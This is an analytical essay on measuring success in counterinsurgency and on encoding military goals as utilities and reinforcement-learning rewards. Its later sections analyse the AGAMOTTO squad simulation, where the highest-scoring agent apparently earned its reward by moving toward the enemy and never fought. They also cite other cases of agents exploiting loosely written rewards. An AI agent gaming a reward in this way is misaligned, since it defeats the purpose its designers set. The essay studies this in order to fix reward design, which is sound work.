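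Analysts in many fields estimate things that they cannot see by combining several imperfect indicators and hoping that the errors cancel. How well this works depends on whether the errors have a common cause. If each of n indicators has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then the average of the n indicators has an error variance of

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Averaging nine indicators with uncorrelated errors (ρ = 0) reduces the variance to 11 per cent of σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to about 56 per cent, and adding more indicators cannot reduce it below 50 per cent. In the district, fear of the insurgents could distort survey answers, tips to the police and people's choice of court at the same time. A staff with a long list of indicators might then feel well informed but be misled by all of them.

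Staffs also need to decide which hidden quantity they are estimating. Connable notes that some documents on the Hamlet Evaluation System, the American scheme for rating Vietnamese villages, described it as measuring government control, while others described it as measuring active support. The two can differ because people may obey whoever holds their village without supporting them. Control is easier to observe than support, and it affects how almost every other indicator should be interpreted.

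### Kalyvas on violence and control

In his 2006 book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas focused mainly on selective violence against civilians, in which an armed group kills or punishes a particular person for helping the other side. The group needs to know who has been helping, and it usually learns this from neighbours, who will denounce someone only if they expect the group to protect them from revenge.

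The amount of selective violence therefore depends on who controls the area. Where one side has complete control, few residents dare to help its rival, so it has little reason to kill anyone. Where one side is dominant but the rival can still get in, some residents help the rival and others feel safe enough to denounce them, so killings become common. Where the two sides are evenly matched, Kalyvas expects few selective killings, because informing is too dangerous. He tested the theory on killings in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the civil war of the 1940s, and found that they broadly fitted this pattern.

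If he is right, a district with few killings could be under firm government control, under firm insurgent control or evenly divided between the two. The table shows two invented districts with the same reported violence over six months.

| | Northern district | Southern district |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks on patrols | 1 | 1 |
| Who holds the roads after dark | Police | Insurgents |
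| Where residents take disputes | Official court | Insurgents' court |
| Why there are few killings | Almost nobody dares to help the insurgents | Almost nobody dares to help the government |
| Why there are few attacks on patrols | The insurgents cannot get close | Hardly any patrols go there |

Attacks on soldiers are outside the core of Kalyvas's theory and have a simpler explanation, since insurgents can attack soldiers only where soldiers patrol. A staff that saw only the first two rows would rate the districts equal. A planning tool that gave attacks a fixed negative weight could do worse, because sending troops into the southern district would probably raise the number of attacks at first. The tool would then score that plan below leaving the insurgents alone.

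Falling numbers are just as ambiguous. White points out that incidents may decline because insurgents have left an area for their own reasons, or because troops have moved their patrols to places without insurgents. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Connable's work, *Embracing the Fog of War*, describes two hamlets with identical profiles where roadside bombs increase. In one, a beaten enemy is making a last effort, while in the other, more insurgents are settling in among the population. The reviewer concludes that both the meaning and the importance of the variable change from place to place. In an objective function, the weight on roadside bombs should therefore have a different sign in each hamlet.

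In *Measuring Effectiveness in Irregular Warfare*, Clancy and Crossett (2007) tried to make measures usable despite this problem. Small Wars Journal cites their article for the point that officials too often interpret the same numbers differently, and concludes that analysts need a framework that gives each measure a meaning. In the market district, the framework might include a rule, easy enough for software to follow, that treats attacks as bad news wherever the police hold the roads at night, and as expected for the first few months after troops enter an area that insurgents held.

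Any single indicator is ambiguous, but much of the ambiguity goes away once a staff knows who controls the ground. Some remains because an analyst who knows who controls a hamlet still could not tell from that whether the bombs there were a last effort, and because control can change between reports.

### Late effects with many causes

Whether a campaign counts as a success can depend on when it is judged. Britain regarded the Malayan Emergency as won in 1960, but the Malayan communists did not surrender until 1989, as Griffin notes. Israel suppressed armed groups in Gaza in the early 1970s, but the threat returned in a different form about fifteen years later. Connor reports that Rwandan troops had considerable success against insurgents in Mozambique's Cabo Delgado province, but that attacks appear to have increased after the troops left.

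Tyler Fleming, a former intelligence sergeant with US special forces, describes longer chains of consequences in *AI Enhanced Risks to Irregular Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He argues that American aid to Afghan fighters in the 1980s, which helped push out the Soviet army, also contributed to the conditions that produced the Taliban and sheltered al-Qaeda. France's quick intervention in Mali in 2013 turned into a long counterinsurgency campaign that helped end French influence across the Sahel.

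A staff can plan for the delay in Mozambique by continuing to count after the troops go home. But in the Afghan case, hundreds of later decisions by other people lay between the aid and the attacks of September 2001, and nobody in 1980 could have written a measure that covered them. Any usable definition of success needs a cutoff, and choosing one means judging how much of the future the planners should be responsible for. If nobody chooses, the software's settings will determine the cutoff without anyone noticing. For example, with the daily discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, an outcome fifteen years away has practically no weight.

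It is also hard to work out what caused a result. White found that assessments in Afghanistan often overlooked local political disputes and quarrels within tribes, which could change the stability of an area without any action by the coalition. Malaya has long served as a model for counterinsurgents, but Connor points out that the rebels there were outnumbered, drew their support from one minority and had no help from across a border. They might also have lost to a different strategy, but this is very hard to tell because the campaign happened only once.

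Small measures that an army repeats many times are easier to judge, as Morse and Kimball found with bombing raids. If a brigade sets up police posts in twenty villages and leaves twenty similar villages without them, the difference between the groups is some evidence of the posts' effect, and stronger evidence if a lottery decides which villages get them. The claim that analysts cannot trace effects is therefore strong for whole campaigns but fairly weak for repeated local measures.

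### Opponents who notice the measure

Suppose the brigade withdraws its troops from any district that has gone two months without an attack. Insurgents could discover this rule by watching which districts the troops leave, then hold their fire for two months while continuing to collect their tax. Theorists treat this as an adversarial form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target.

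*AI and Irregular Warfare* (Egel, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) predicts that this problem will affect software badly, because the data available in irregular conflicts are liable to be scarce, denied, shallow, corrupted and prone to manipulation by adversaries. It does not document a case of this happening. Rolander gives the Taliban as an example of an opponent that understood the Americans' habits and planned to outlast them, but the weakness he describes is impatience, which is not quite the same as a particular indicator that someone could game. The reasoning that opponents can game indicators is stronger than the direct evidence for it.

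Indicators also differ in how much an opponent must give up to fake them. The insurgents lose very little by holding fire for two months. To fake a fall in taxes paid, they would have to stop taking the traders' money, and while they did so the brigade would be achieving its aim. They could still pause collection during the week of the monthly survey, so the staff should vary the dates. An opponent usually has to give up more to fake a measure close to the mission's purpose than one close to the soldiers' own activity, which is a good reason to prefer the former even when it is harder to collect.

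### Totals, and Connable's alternative

Averages can hide large changes even when an indicator means the same thing everywhere. Suppose that the share of traders who pay the insurgents falls from 60 to 40 per cent in five districts and rises from 40 to 60 per cent in five others of equal size. The average stays at 50 per cent, and a minister who saw only that figure would conclude that nothing had changed. Reporting the districts separately solves this problem, but it does not help with the two hamlets, where the numbers of roadside bombs have different meanings and adding them makes no sense.

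In *Embracing the Fog of War* (RAND, 2012), Connable argued that counterinsurgency doctrine asked local commanders to adapt to local conditions, while the assessment system collected their numbers and added them up at headquarters. He studied Vietnam and Afghanistan and found the system failing at three points: the choice of what to count, the accuracy and consistency of the counts, and the interpretation of the results. The extreme case was Vietnam, where officials combined reports on about 12,000 hamlets into a single number for pacification and tracked changes in it to a hundredth of a per cent.

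Connable's alternative was "contextual assessment", a bottom-up process described in Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012). Commanders write an account of their own area, using numbers where they are locally meaningful, and each higher headquarters adds its view without reducing the accounts below to a score. The same notice adds that the Department of Defense published new doctrine after Connable finished his manuscript, and that the international force in Afghanistan revised its assessment process.

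An officer under pressure to show progress can do so as easily in prose as in numbers. Some of the best evidence against relying on written accounts comes from Connable's own research. He found that commanding generals in Vietnam sent Washington long narrative assessments so full of stock phrases and stray detail that they were of little use. One described the morale of South Vietnamese units as "good" without offering evidence or explaining what good meant. Advisers in the provinces wrote far better reports, and in 1969 headquarters limited these to four pages to make them easier to read.

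Context also takes a long time to read. A commander with 300 districts cannot read 300 essays a month, and if a language model summarises them, somebody has to check that the summaries keep the local details the essays were written to record. According to Small Wars Journal, Craig Cohen of the U.S. Institute of Peace preferred an aggregate index of indicators to reliance on one or two. An index reduces dependence on a single bad measure, but it produces the kind of total that Connable distrusted. A sensible compromise is to build a separate index for each district, interpret its indicators to suit that district, and avoid adding the districts' scores together.

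### The complaint in 2026

In his essay, Rolander blames this problem on three institutional biases in the US defence establishment. First, it favours what it can count, because counts satisfy everyone from the operator to the congressional committee that provides the money. Second, it works on short timescales, since officers change jobs about every three years and elections come every four, while opponents plan for decades. Third, the armed forces promote and equip people mainly for conventional war. The Pentagon's own Irregular Warfare Center discussed his argument in its *IWC Spotlight* (2026) and agreed that irregular warfare calls for different ways of measuring and recognising success.

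Rolander objects to the institution rewarding people for the wrong numbers, not to measurement itself. He writes that the decisive variables do not appear on any dashboard, but his first recommendation is a set of mandatory measures of how well authorities govern and how the population behaves. He says that prototypes exist in the special operations and civil affairs communities. He also wants commanders to answer for results over periods longer than a single posting. A planning tool trained on the institution's reports and evaluations would probably favor the same wrong numbers.

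### Could AI measure effects better than people do?

In *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem* (2018), Brad DeWees, then an Air Force captain and a doctoral student at Harvard, argued that software could improve on human judgement in irregular warfare. He suggested that when officers try to judge the effect of an action, they answer an easier question without noticing. They may report the effect that they or their superiors wanted. They may picture one stereotyped enemy instead of many different people, and people tend to overestimate how much fear an adversary will feel and underestimate the anger. Or they may consider only immediate, local effects.

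DeWees proposed training algorithms to detect emotions in text, faces and voices, then tracking how those emotions spread from an event over days and weeks. Distinguishing fear from anger matters because frightened people see more risk in fighting on, while angry people see less and want revenge. A program that measures fear in voices would use the same method after a battle as before it, rather than one adjusted to produce good news for superiors. He thought algorithms might eventually measure a population's trust in its government as well.

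DeWees's point about human judgement is a good reply to people who distrust metrics, because a staff that gives up its indicators falls back on officers' impressions, which have all the faults he describes. His proposal would also help with late and scattered effects, since software can keep monitoring speech long after a patrol has left. But he presented no trial of such a system, and he concedes that nobody can observe intentions directly or fully account for the effects of even one action. Emotions are also an ambiguous proxy, since a trader who sounds frightened could fear the insurgents, the soldiers or the person recording her. Egel and colleagues' warning about manipulated data applies too, because people who know that someone is analysing their phone calls can change how they talk.

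Erol Yayboke and Nickolas Wilcox make a stronger claim in a 2026 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They write that attitudes and beliefs can now serve as tangible metrics, given data designed for the purpose. They offer no validation study, and both work for companies in or near this business, FilterLabs.AI and the contractor CACI. They advise defining the strategic objective before collecting any data, which does not resolve the disagreement over end states.

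### What the Iraq data showed

The best answer to the pessimists comes from research that tracked small areas over time. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter, 2011) models insurgency as a contest between rebels who use violence, a government that provides services and hunts rebels, and civilians who decide whether to tell the government what they know. In this model, better services should make civilians more willing to share information, which should reduce attacks. The researchers tested this by comparing military records of attacks in Iraqi districts with spending on local reconstruction. From the summer of 2007, more spending on services was associated with less insurgent violence. Later work by the same group found that small projects did best, especially where there were enough troops to secure the area.

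These results considerably weaken two of the six premises. They show that analysts can sometimes link a type of action to an effect within months, and that differences between districts, which make a national total unreliable, help researchers compare places. Connable himself quotes Kalyvas and a colleague describing the Vietnam hamlet ratings as a uniquely systematic record of a civil war, so data that failed as a national score could still be valuable to people who analyzed each hamlet separately.

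The studies also have limits. Officers did not choose projects at random, and they may have spent money where they already expected calm. The large American troop increase in Iraq happened at the same time. The studies measured recorded attacks, which can fall for bad reasons as well as good ones, although a theory about why civilians share information makes the numbers more meaningful than a bare count. Fewer attacks also did not amount to the desired end state. Jost writes that violence in Iraq declined during the troop increase but that the gains did not last once US forces withdrew, because local institutions lacked the capacity or legitimacy to maintain them. A programme can measurably reduce violence while the political outcome worsens.

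Research of this kind does little to account for opponents who adapt, since a relationship that held in 2008 may not hold after insurgents learn to exploit it. It also can't determine whose end state a government should adopt. The findings are most useful to a planning tool for forecasting, where they could help predict how a clinic or a police post will affect attacks over the next six months. They don't establish how much a fall in attacks is worth.

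### How different is conventional war?

The Strategic Studies Quarterly reviewer thought Connable's criticism of centralised totals might apply to all wars, and wondered why he confined it to counterinsurgency. The objection has some merit, since Jost also says that measuring success is a problem in conventional war, though a smaller one.

Brookings' *Assessing Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Missions* explains that observers of a conventional war can usually tell who is ahead from the movement of the front lines, rates of loss, weapons production and the state of supplies, even if the final outcome is hard to predict. Capturing a town means much the same thing in every sector, and a tank factory makes much the same contribution wherever it stands. Connable accepts that quantitative assessment had merit in the Second World War for similar reasons. The Allies wanted the unconditional surrender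 of the Axis powers, and analysts could argue logically that destroying a ball-bearing plant would shorten the war.

Some of these difficulties apply almost unchanged to conventional warfare. Conventional enemies adapt at least as quickly as insurgents do, as the U-boats that slipped into the Mediterranean submerged show. A lull in enemy air attacks can mean that the enemy has run out of aircraft or is saving them. The will to go on fighting is as invisible in a national government as in a village. A conventional victory may also achieve only the first part of a political aim. Rolander notes that regime change in Iraq and Libya happened on schedule and that years of instability followed.

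The Korean War suggests that a war's aim may affect how success is measured more than the type of enemy does. While General MacArthur's forces were advancing up the peninsula, he tried to keep his superiors focused on ground gained and overall victory. After the Chinese intervened and drove the UN forces south, the United States turned to a war of attrition in 1951. Connable, drawing on work by Scott Sigmund Gartner and Marissa Edmund Myers, writes that leaders then began to define the end state vaguely, for example as bringing the enemy to the negotiating table, and to assess progress by counting enemy dead. Regular armies still faced each other across a front line, so the change in measures seems to have come from the loss of a clear objective rather than a shift to irregular warfare.

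## Writing success as a numerical reward

Even a government that knows exactly what end state it wants must express it in numbers before software can use it to rank plans. Designers mostly do this in one of two ways. A reinforcement-learning agent receives rewards over time, and training increases the total. A tool that compares finished plans usually gives each possible outcome a utility, a single number for how good it is, and averages the utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

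### Two kinds of score

For an exercise that lasts n steps, the total reward is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

where γ, as before, makes later rewards count for less. The designer writes a list of events and payments, such as +1 for each trader who reaches the market untaxed and −20 for each soldier killed. Training responds only to the total. If γ is close to 1, twenty points collected in small amounts along the way are as good as twenty points for accomplishing the mission.

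A weighted utility needs two formulas:

expected utility of a plan = p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + pₘUₘ

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here p₁ is the probability that the plan leads to the first outcome, and U₁ is the utility of that outcome. Each U is a weighted sum, like the earlier score for the district, in which the x's are features of the outcome such as ground held or lives lost.

If an agent's only reward comes at the end of the exercise and equals the utility U, the behaviour with the highest expected reward is also the plan with the highest expected utility. Designers rarely rely on this final reward alone, because an agent that starts by moving at random may never reach a good ending and so never learn that good endings are rewarded.

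Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, a dissertation by a Marine officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, uses a score that combines both forms. His agents play Atlatl, a simple combat simulation on a hexagonal grid, in which the score is

blue's city points + damage blue inflicts − red's city points − damage red inflicts

The cities are worth a total of 24 points per phase (one side's turn), divided equally among them. Each unit starts with 100 strength points. When a unit falls below 50, the simulation removes it and gives the opponent its remaining points. Destroying a unit is therefore worth 100 points, about as much as holding the only city for four phases. Black notes that users can easily change these values, and a commander who would not give up a unit to hold the city for five phases should change them.

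The definition of control also affects the score. In Atlatl, a side that enters a city keeps control of it after leaving, until an enemy unit enters. That rule is reasonable for a game between two small armies, but in the market district a patrol would count as controlling every village it had driven through.

Black's agents learned from a different formula:

reward = (rise in score, or 0 if the score fell) × (current strength ÷ original strength) + 25 when the game ends

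A gain of 24 points gives a reward of 24 to a force at full strength and 12 to a force at half strength. The reward is zero for any turn in which the score falls, so losses affect the agent's total reward only by reducing its rewards for later gains. The agents thus learned from one definition of success, while Black judged them by another. This is common and often sensible, as long as someone checks the second measure.

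### Changing one weight

Suppose the brigade wants to take the compound where the insurgents hold their court, and the staff values this at 100 points. Plan A is a night assault with a 90 per cent chance of success, and the staff expects it to kill three civilians on average. Plan B is a cordon followed by talks, with a 60 per cent chance of success and an average of half a civilian death. If v is the number of points subtracted for each civilian death, then

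Plan A = 0.9 × 100 − 3v = 90 − 3v

Plan B = 0.6 × 100 − 0.5v = 60 − 0.5v

| Points subtracted per civilian death (v) | Plan A | Plan B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 57.5 | Plan A, the assault |
| 12 | 54 | 54 | Tie |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | Plan B, the cordon |

The commander only has to decide whether v is above or below 12, not give an exact value. That is, she has to decide whether she would accept one more civilian death to improve the chance of taking the compound by 12 percentage points. The question is unpleasant, but an experienced officer can answer it more meaningfully than a request for "the weight on civilian harm".

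The answer also depends on the forecast. If the assault would kill two civilians on average instead of three, the two plans tie at v = 20 instead of 12. A commander who set v at 15 would get the cordon with a forecast of three deaths and the assault with a forecast of two, and the staff could easily have got the forecast wrong by one.

Both formulas also contain assumptions that a user might not notice. Averaging makes three certain deaths equal to a 1 per cent chance of 300 deaths. Adding makes each extra death, or each extra compound, count as much as the first.

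### The case for explicit trade-offs

Three Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), argue in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* that commanders should write such values down. They divide any decision into four steps. A pilot hunting a surface-to-air missile system first lists her alternatives, such as attacking from long range or close in. She then lists the possible results, which here are the four combinations of destroying the system or not and surviving or not. Next she estimates the probability of each result under each alternative. Finally, she decides how much each result is worth, weighing the system's destruction against her own life and the lives of others in a common unit.

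The article recommends giving the first three steps mostly to machines, because they can explore more alternatives than people can and people are bad at estimating probabilities, especially for chains of events. It reserves the fourth step for people. A commander might give 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. If these numbers are right, she should be indifferent between destroying one carrier with no losses and destroying two carriers while losing two fighters, since both score 1,000. If she strongly prefers one, the points are wrong and she should change them.

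This test is the most useful part of the proposal because it turns an abstract weight into a choice between two situations that an officer can picture. But changing the points will not always be enough, because jets become more valuable to a commander as she runs out of them, and a fixed weight cannot reflect that. At two jets per carrier, losing 24 jets for 12 carriers counts as an even trade, even if those are her only jets and she needs them to defend her own fleet the next day.

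DeWees and colleagues also cite accountability as a reason to state the trade-off explicitly. If nobody does, the machine's calculation will still contain one, and people can use the calculation to avoid responsibility. They expect commanders to record, for example, that a subordinate has a 12 per cent chance of dying on a mission and that the target is worth the risk. They add that subordinates, and potentially machines, could act on a written set of values when they couldn't reach the commander. They think this would reflect her values better than even the most carefully written commander's intent.

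That last claim is much harder to accept. A statement of intent is meant to help when something unforeseen happens, but a utility function covers only the results that somebody thought to list. The article offers no trial comparing the two. It does warn that a "rational" choice in this sense is not necessarily ethical or successful, since the method optimises whatever values the commander supplies.

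### Values that resist a price

Many people think that some things should not be given a numerical value. DeWees and colleagues acknowledge that ethical theories like deontology and consequentialism differ on whether to make such trade-offs. A consequentialist judges an act by its results, so weighing lives against an objective is at least the right kind of exercise, while a deontologist holds that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve.

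The law of armed conflict has a rule of this second kind, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians regardless of the military advantage. No finite weight can reproduce it. If the penalty v for each civilian death is 20 and a certain capture of the compound is worth 100, the software will accept four civilian deaths to get it. If another staff values the compound at 1,000, the software will accept 49. Raising v only moves the limit, and making v infinite would rule out almost every operation, because nearly all of them put civilians at some risk. A rule against deliberate attacks works better as a constraint that a plan must satisfy before anyone scores it.

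Most planning decisions involve unintended harm, for which the law does require a comparison. It prohibits attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, without specifying how much harm a given advantage justifies. A commander who refuses to write down v still has to choose, and if she approves the assault given the staff's original forecast, she has acted as though v were below 12.

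This does not mean that she has a fixed trade-off she would apply elsewhere. She may accept the risk at the compound because the residents have begged her to close the court, but refuse the same odds in the next village. According to a War on the Rocks article on campaign design, further analysis cannot settle which risks are acceptable or which objectives must prevail, and setting such priorities is a human function of command. DeWees and colleagues would agree that humans should set the priorities, but they would let commanders build their values into a system in advance so that it could act at machine speed. A planning tool has to wait for approval anyway, so its users gain little from fixing v in advance and can reconsider it for each operation.

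Software can also keep the quantities separate. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective (Mannion, Devlin, Mason and colleagues, 2017, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). If a Plan C had a 55 per cent chance of taking the compound and killed two civilians on average, the tool could discard it without knowing v, because Plan B is better on both counts, but it could not choose between Plan A and Plan B.

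### A squad told to attack and destroy

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an experiment in which the reward did not match the mission. AGAMOTTO is a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, intended to help leaders of small units rehearse a plan or generate a new one. It connects the Tactical Assault Kit, a mapping and planning application that US forces use widely, to a combat simulator called RIDE. The rehearsal function worked in early tests, in that a simulated squad followed the route a user had drawn, but generating courses of action went less well.

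The test used the task "attack to destroy", which requires a leader to make an enemy force ineffective. Commanders typically measure this by the reduction in enemy numbers, and Corbett chose the task because it is simple and easy to measure. A friendly squad of about ten soldiers faced an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. Both sides had small arms and no vehicles, artillery or aircraft. The learning agent that controlled the friendly squad received only two pieces of information, its own position and the expected position of its objective. These were the rewards:

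| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (the episode ends in success) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (the episode ends in failure) | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
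| 5,000 decisions reached (the episode ends) | 0 |

The paper's text also mentions small penalties at each step to encourage faster solutions, but the table includes no such penalty and none for letting time run out.

Corbett allowed six hours for training, reasoning that a squad or platoon leader rarely has longer to plan, and used a desktop computer costing 4,000 to 5,000 dollars. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed. The learning method, soft actor-critic, encourages the agent to keep trying varied actions. The baseline run added a small "curiosity" bonus for unfamiliar situations, and four further runs each changed one thing from the baseline.

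| Run | Average reward | Minutes | Enemy kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 228.9 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 155.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 209.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shorter training horizon | 8.66 | 211.6 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward or penalty for individual soldiers | 2.04 | 211.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

All five runs finished in time, and their rewards stabilized, which usually indicates that an agent has learned something. But in the run with the highest average reward, 8.66, the squad killed no enemies. The only run in which it killed any had an average reward of 2.04. Anyone who chose the agent with the highest reward would have picked a squad that did not carry out its task.

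The 2.04 comes from a run with a slightly different scoring rule, which did not score individual soldiers, but this makes little difference. If the last two columns count soldiers, scoring them would add 0.45 for the kill and subtract 0.25 for the losses, giving 2.24. Corbett does not define the columns, but they seem much more likely to count soldiers than whole squads. Losing a squad in every episode would have taken 10 points from the lower-learning-rate run each time, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.77. Corbett also writes that none of the runs achieved the ratio of kills to survivors that would count as success, which would be odd if one of them had destroyed the enemy squad every time.

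### What the reward table paid for

A possible explanation, inferred from the published reward table and not Corbett's own finding, is that an agent could build up a high score without firing a shot. A squad that moved closer to the enemy on all 5,000 decisions would earn 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points. Destroying an enemy squad of ten earns 5 + (10 × 0.45) = 9.5 points and ends the episode, so the squad can earn nothing more for approaching.

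The squad could earn points without making progress. One step closer and one step back earn 0.002 − 0.0008 = 0.0012 points and leave the squad where it started. Repeating this for a whole episode would earn 3 points. The three highest averages are well above that, so equal steps back and forth cannot account for them. But the table awards points per decision, not per metre, so nine short steps forward and one long step back to the start earn 0.0172 points. Repeating this 500 times would earn 8.6, very close to the best run's 8.66. A squad that spent most of the episode walking towards a distant enemy could have got the same score. The averages do not show which of these happened, although a record of the squad's positions would.

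After the first 250 decisions, a squad certain to win without losses would earn more by winning than by approaching for the rest of the episode. But victory was not certain, and losing the whole squad took away 5 + (10 × 0.5) = 10 points, slightly more than the 9.5 points earned by winning. Leaving aside the winner's casualties and any kills by the loser, a fight with even odds was worth (0.5 × 9.5) − (0.5 × 10) = −0.25 points. The agent therefore had no reason to start a fight until it was better than its opponent, and it could hardly become better without fighting.

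The fifth run fits this explanation. Its reward did not count individual soldiers, so the first few casualties did not lower it, and a fight with even odds had an expected reward of zero. That was the only run in which the squad killed anyone. One run is weak evidence, and the difference could be due to chance.

Discounting complicates the comparison. The reported averages appear to be plain sums, but training used a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, which makes even an endless approach worth only 0.002 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 0.2 points. A squad already in contact with the enemy and sure of winning should therefore have fought. But from 1,000 decisions away, the 9.5 points for winning shrank to about 0.0004, less than the reward for a single step forward, so for most of a long approach the agent was in effect learning to move forward.

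Corbett attributes the result to early convergence on a local optimum, meaning that the agent settled on behaviour that was better than any small variation of it but worse than a quite different plan. He concludes that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to suit squad leaders with a few hours to plan, and proposes starting the agent from the leader's own plan, a form of imitation learning. His explanation is compatible with the one above, since a reward that gives points for walking and discourages early fights would create such a local optimum. The two explanations suggest different remedies, though. If the main problem was the size of the training area, a good example to imitate might be enough, but if it was the reward values, the designers should change those as well.

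Other researchers have seen reinforcement-learning agents do this many times. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them, including cases in which agents exploited a loosely written reward. People tend to remember striking anecdotes, so the collection cannot show how often the problem occurs, but it makes the explanation for AGAMOTTO more plausible.

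An extra reward can also cancel out an existing one. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) describes a video game in which computer-controlled fighters earned a reward for staying near their opponent. The developers added a reward for retreating that was large enough to cancel the first one completely. In some episodes, both sides backed away from each other and nobody fought. The developers then halved the added rewards.

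### Potential-based shaping

The rewards for moving closer are an example of reward shaping, the practice of adding small rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Corbett's table does penalise moving away, but by less than half as much as it rewards moving closer.

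Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add such rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The designer first gives every state s (a complete description of the situation at one moment) a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

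The idea resembles height on a hill. A walker who returns to the starting point has climbed exactly as far as she has descended, whatever route she took. Leaving out discounting, the extra rewards over a journey through states A, B and C are

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] = Φ(C) − Φ(A)

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends only on the starting and final states, and returning to the same state in a loop earns nothing. The γ in the formula makes the terms cancel even when later rewards count for less.

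Toryn Klassen's lecture on the paper (2016) gives a small example. A cyclist loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. The cyclist then gains a point on every round trip and does better by circling forever than by finishing. If the designer instead uses potentials that rise by 3 at each stage, a move forward still earns 2, but a move back loses 4, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

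By the theorem, a policy (rule for choosing actions) is best under the shaped reward if and only if it is best under the original reward. This is because shaping lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their order doesn't change. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some problems, so a designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the problem. When γ is 1, the theorem assumes that every exercise ends in the same final state, so the extra rewards add up to the same total whatever route the agent takes.

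For AGAMOTTO, a designer could set the potential at −0.002 for each metre between the squad and the enemy. Without discounting, closing a gap of one kilometre would then earn a total of 2 points, whether the squad took 500 steps or 5,000, and retreating the same distance would lose 2 points. TigerClaw, a StarCraft II scenario, already balances its rewards this way. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) give a force 10 points for each unit that crosses a dry riverbed and take away 10 for each unit that retreats across it, so going back and forth earns nothing.

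Potential-based shaping would have removed the loop in Corbett's reward table, but it might not have produced a squad that could win within six hours. The theorem concerns which policy is best, and training may still fail to find that policy. Ng, Harada and Russell reported substantial savings in learning time, and Klassen's lecture shows their tests on small grid worlds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023), which tried the method on a humanoid robot, found only a marginal gain in learning speed. It also found that potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their size than ordinary shaping rewards, which would help a designer with little time to tune the numbers.

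Potential-based shaping removes one way for intermediate rewards to distort a goal, but it doesn't detect or correct mistakes in the original reward. If that reward makes an even fight unattractive, the best policy will still avoid even fights after shaping.

### What a reward for the market district would need

"Attack to destroy" suits a numerical reward unusually well, because the simulator records when a soldier dies and how far apart the squads are. A reward for letting traders reach the market untaxed would need simulated traders, police and tax collectors who respond to what the troops do. The agent's input would have to include much more than two positions, such as who controls each village after dark.

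Somebody would also have to decide how these simulated people behave. Conventional planners have an advantage here. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes software that generates thousands of options and uses field manuals based on historical experience to judge them by combat outcomes and rate of advance. No manual gives the number of traders who will return to a market for each new police post. The research on reconstruction spending in Iraq comes closest, but it measured attacks rather than taxes paid.

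Corbett's table has no entry for civilians, although the setting is a village. The omission did no harm because the simulated fight involved only two squads. In the district, an agent trained without such an entry would treat a route through a crowded market the same as one through an empty field if both led to the enemy. Distinguishing between them would require v or a constraint.

The penalty for an attack would have to depend on who controls the area. With a fixed penalty, the agent could learn to stay out of the worst villages, much as AGAMOTTO's squad seems to have stayed out of fights.

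The exercise would also have to continue after the troops left, whereas AGAMOTTO's episodes end when one squad is destroyed or the decisions run out. With daily steps, γ would have to be above 0.99. At 0.999, a result one year away keeps about 69 per cent of its value. Longer episodes make learning slower and harder, and AGAMOTTO already took hours to train a single squad. Potential-based shaping could help, since Ng, Harada and Russell also designed potentials based on subgoals. The agent might earn credit for opening a police post and lose the same credit if the post closed, so it could not collect points by repeatedly opening and closing posts.

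A reward for the district would have to include the purpose of the operation, which designers can leave out even in conventional scenarios. In TigerClaw, the force crosses the riverbed and defeats the defenders so that a larger force can pass through. The rewards count units that cross and units destroyed on each side, but not whether the larger force could get through. This probably matters little in TigerClaw, because a force that has beaten the defenders has usually opened the way. It would matter more in the district, where a brigade could kill every known tax collector and find that traders were paying new ones.

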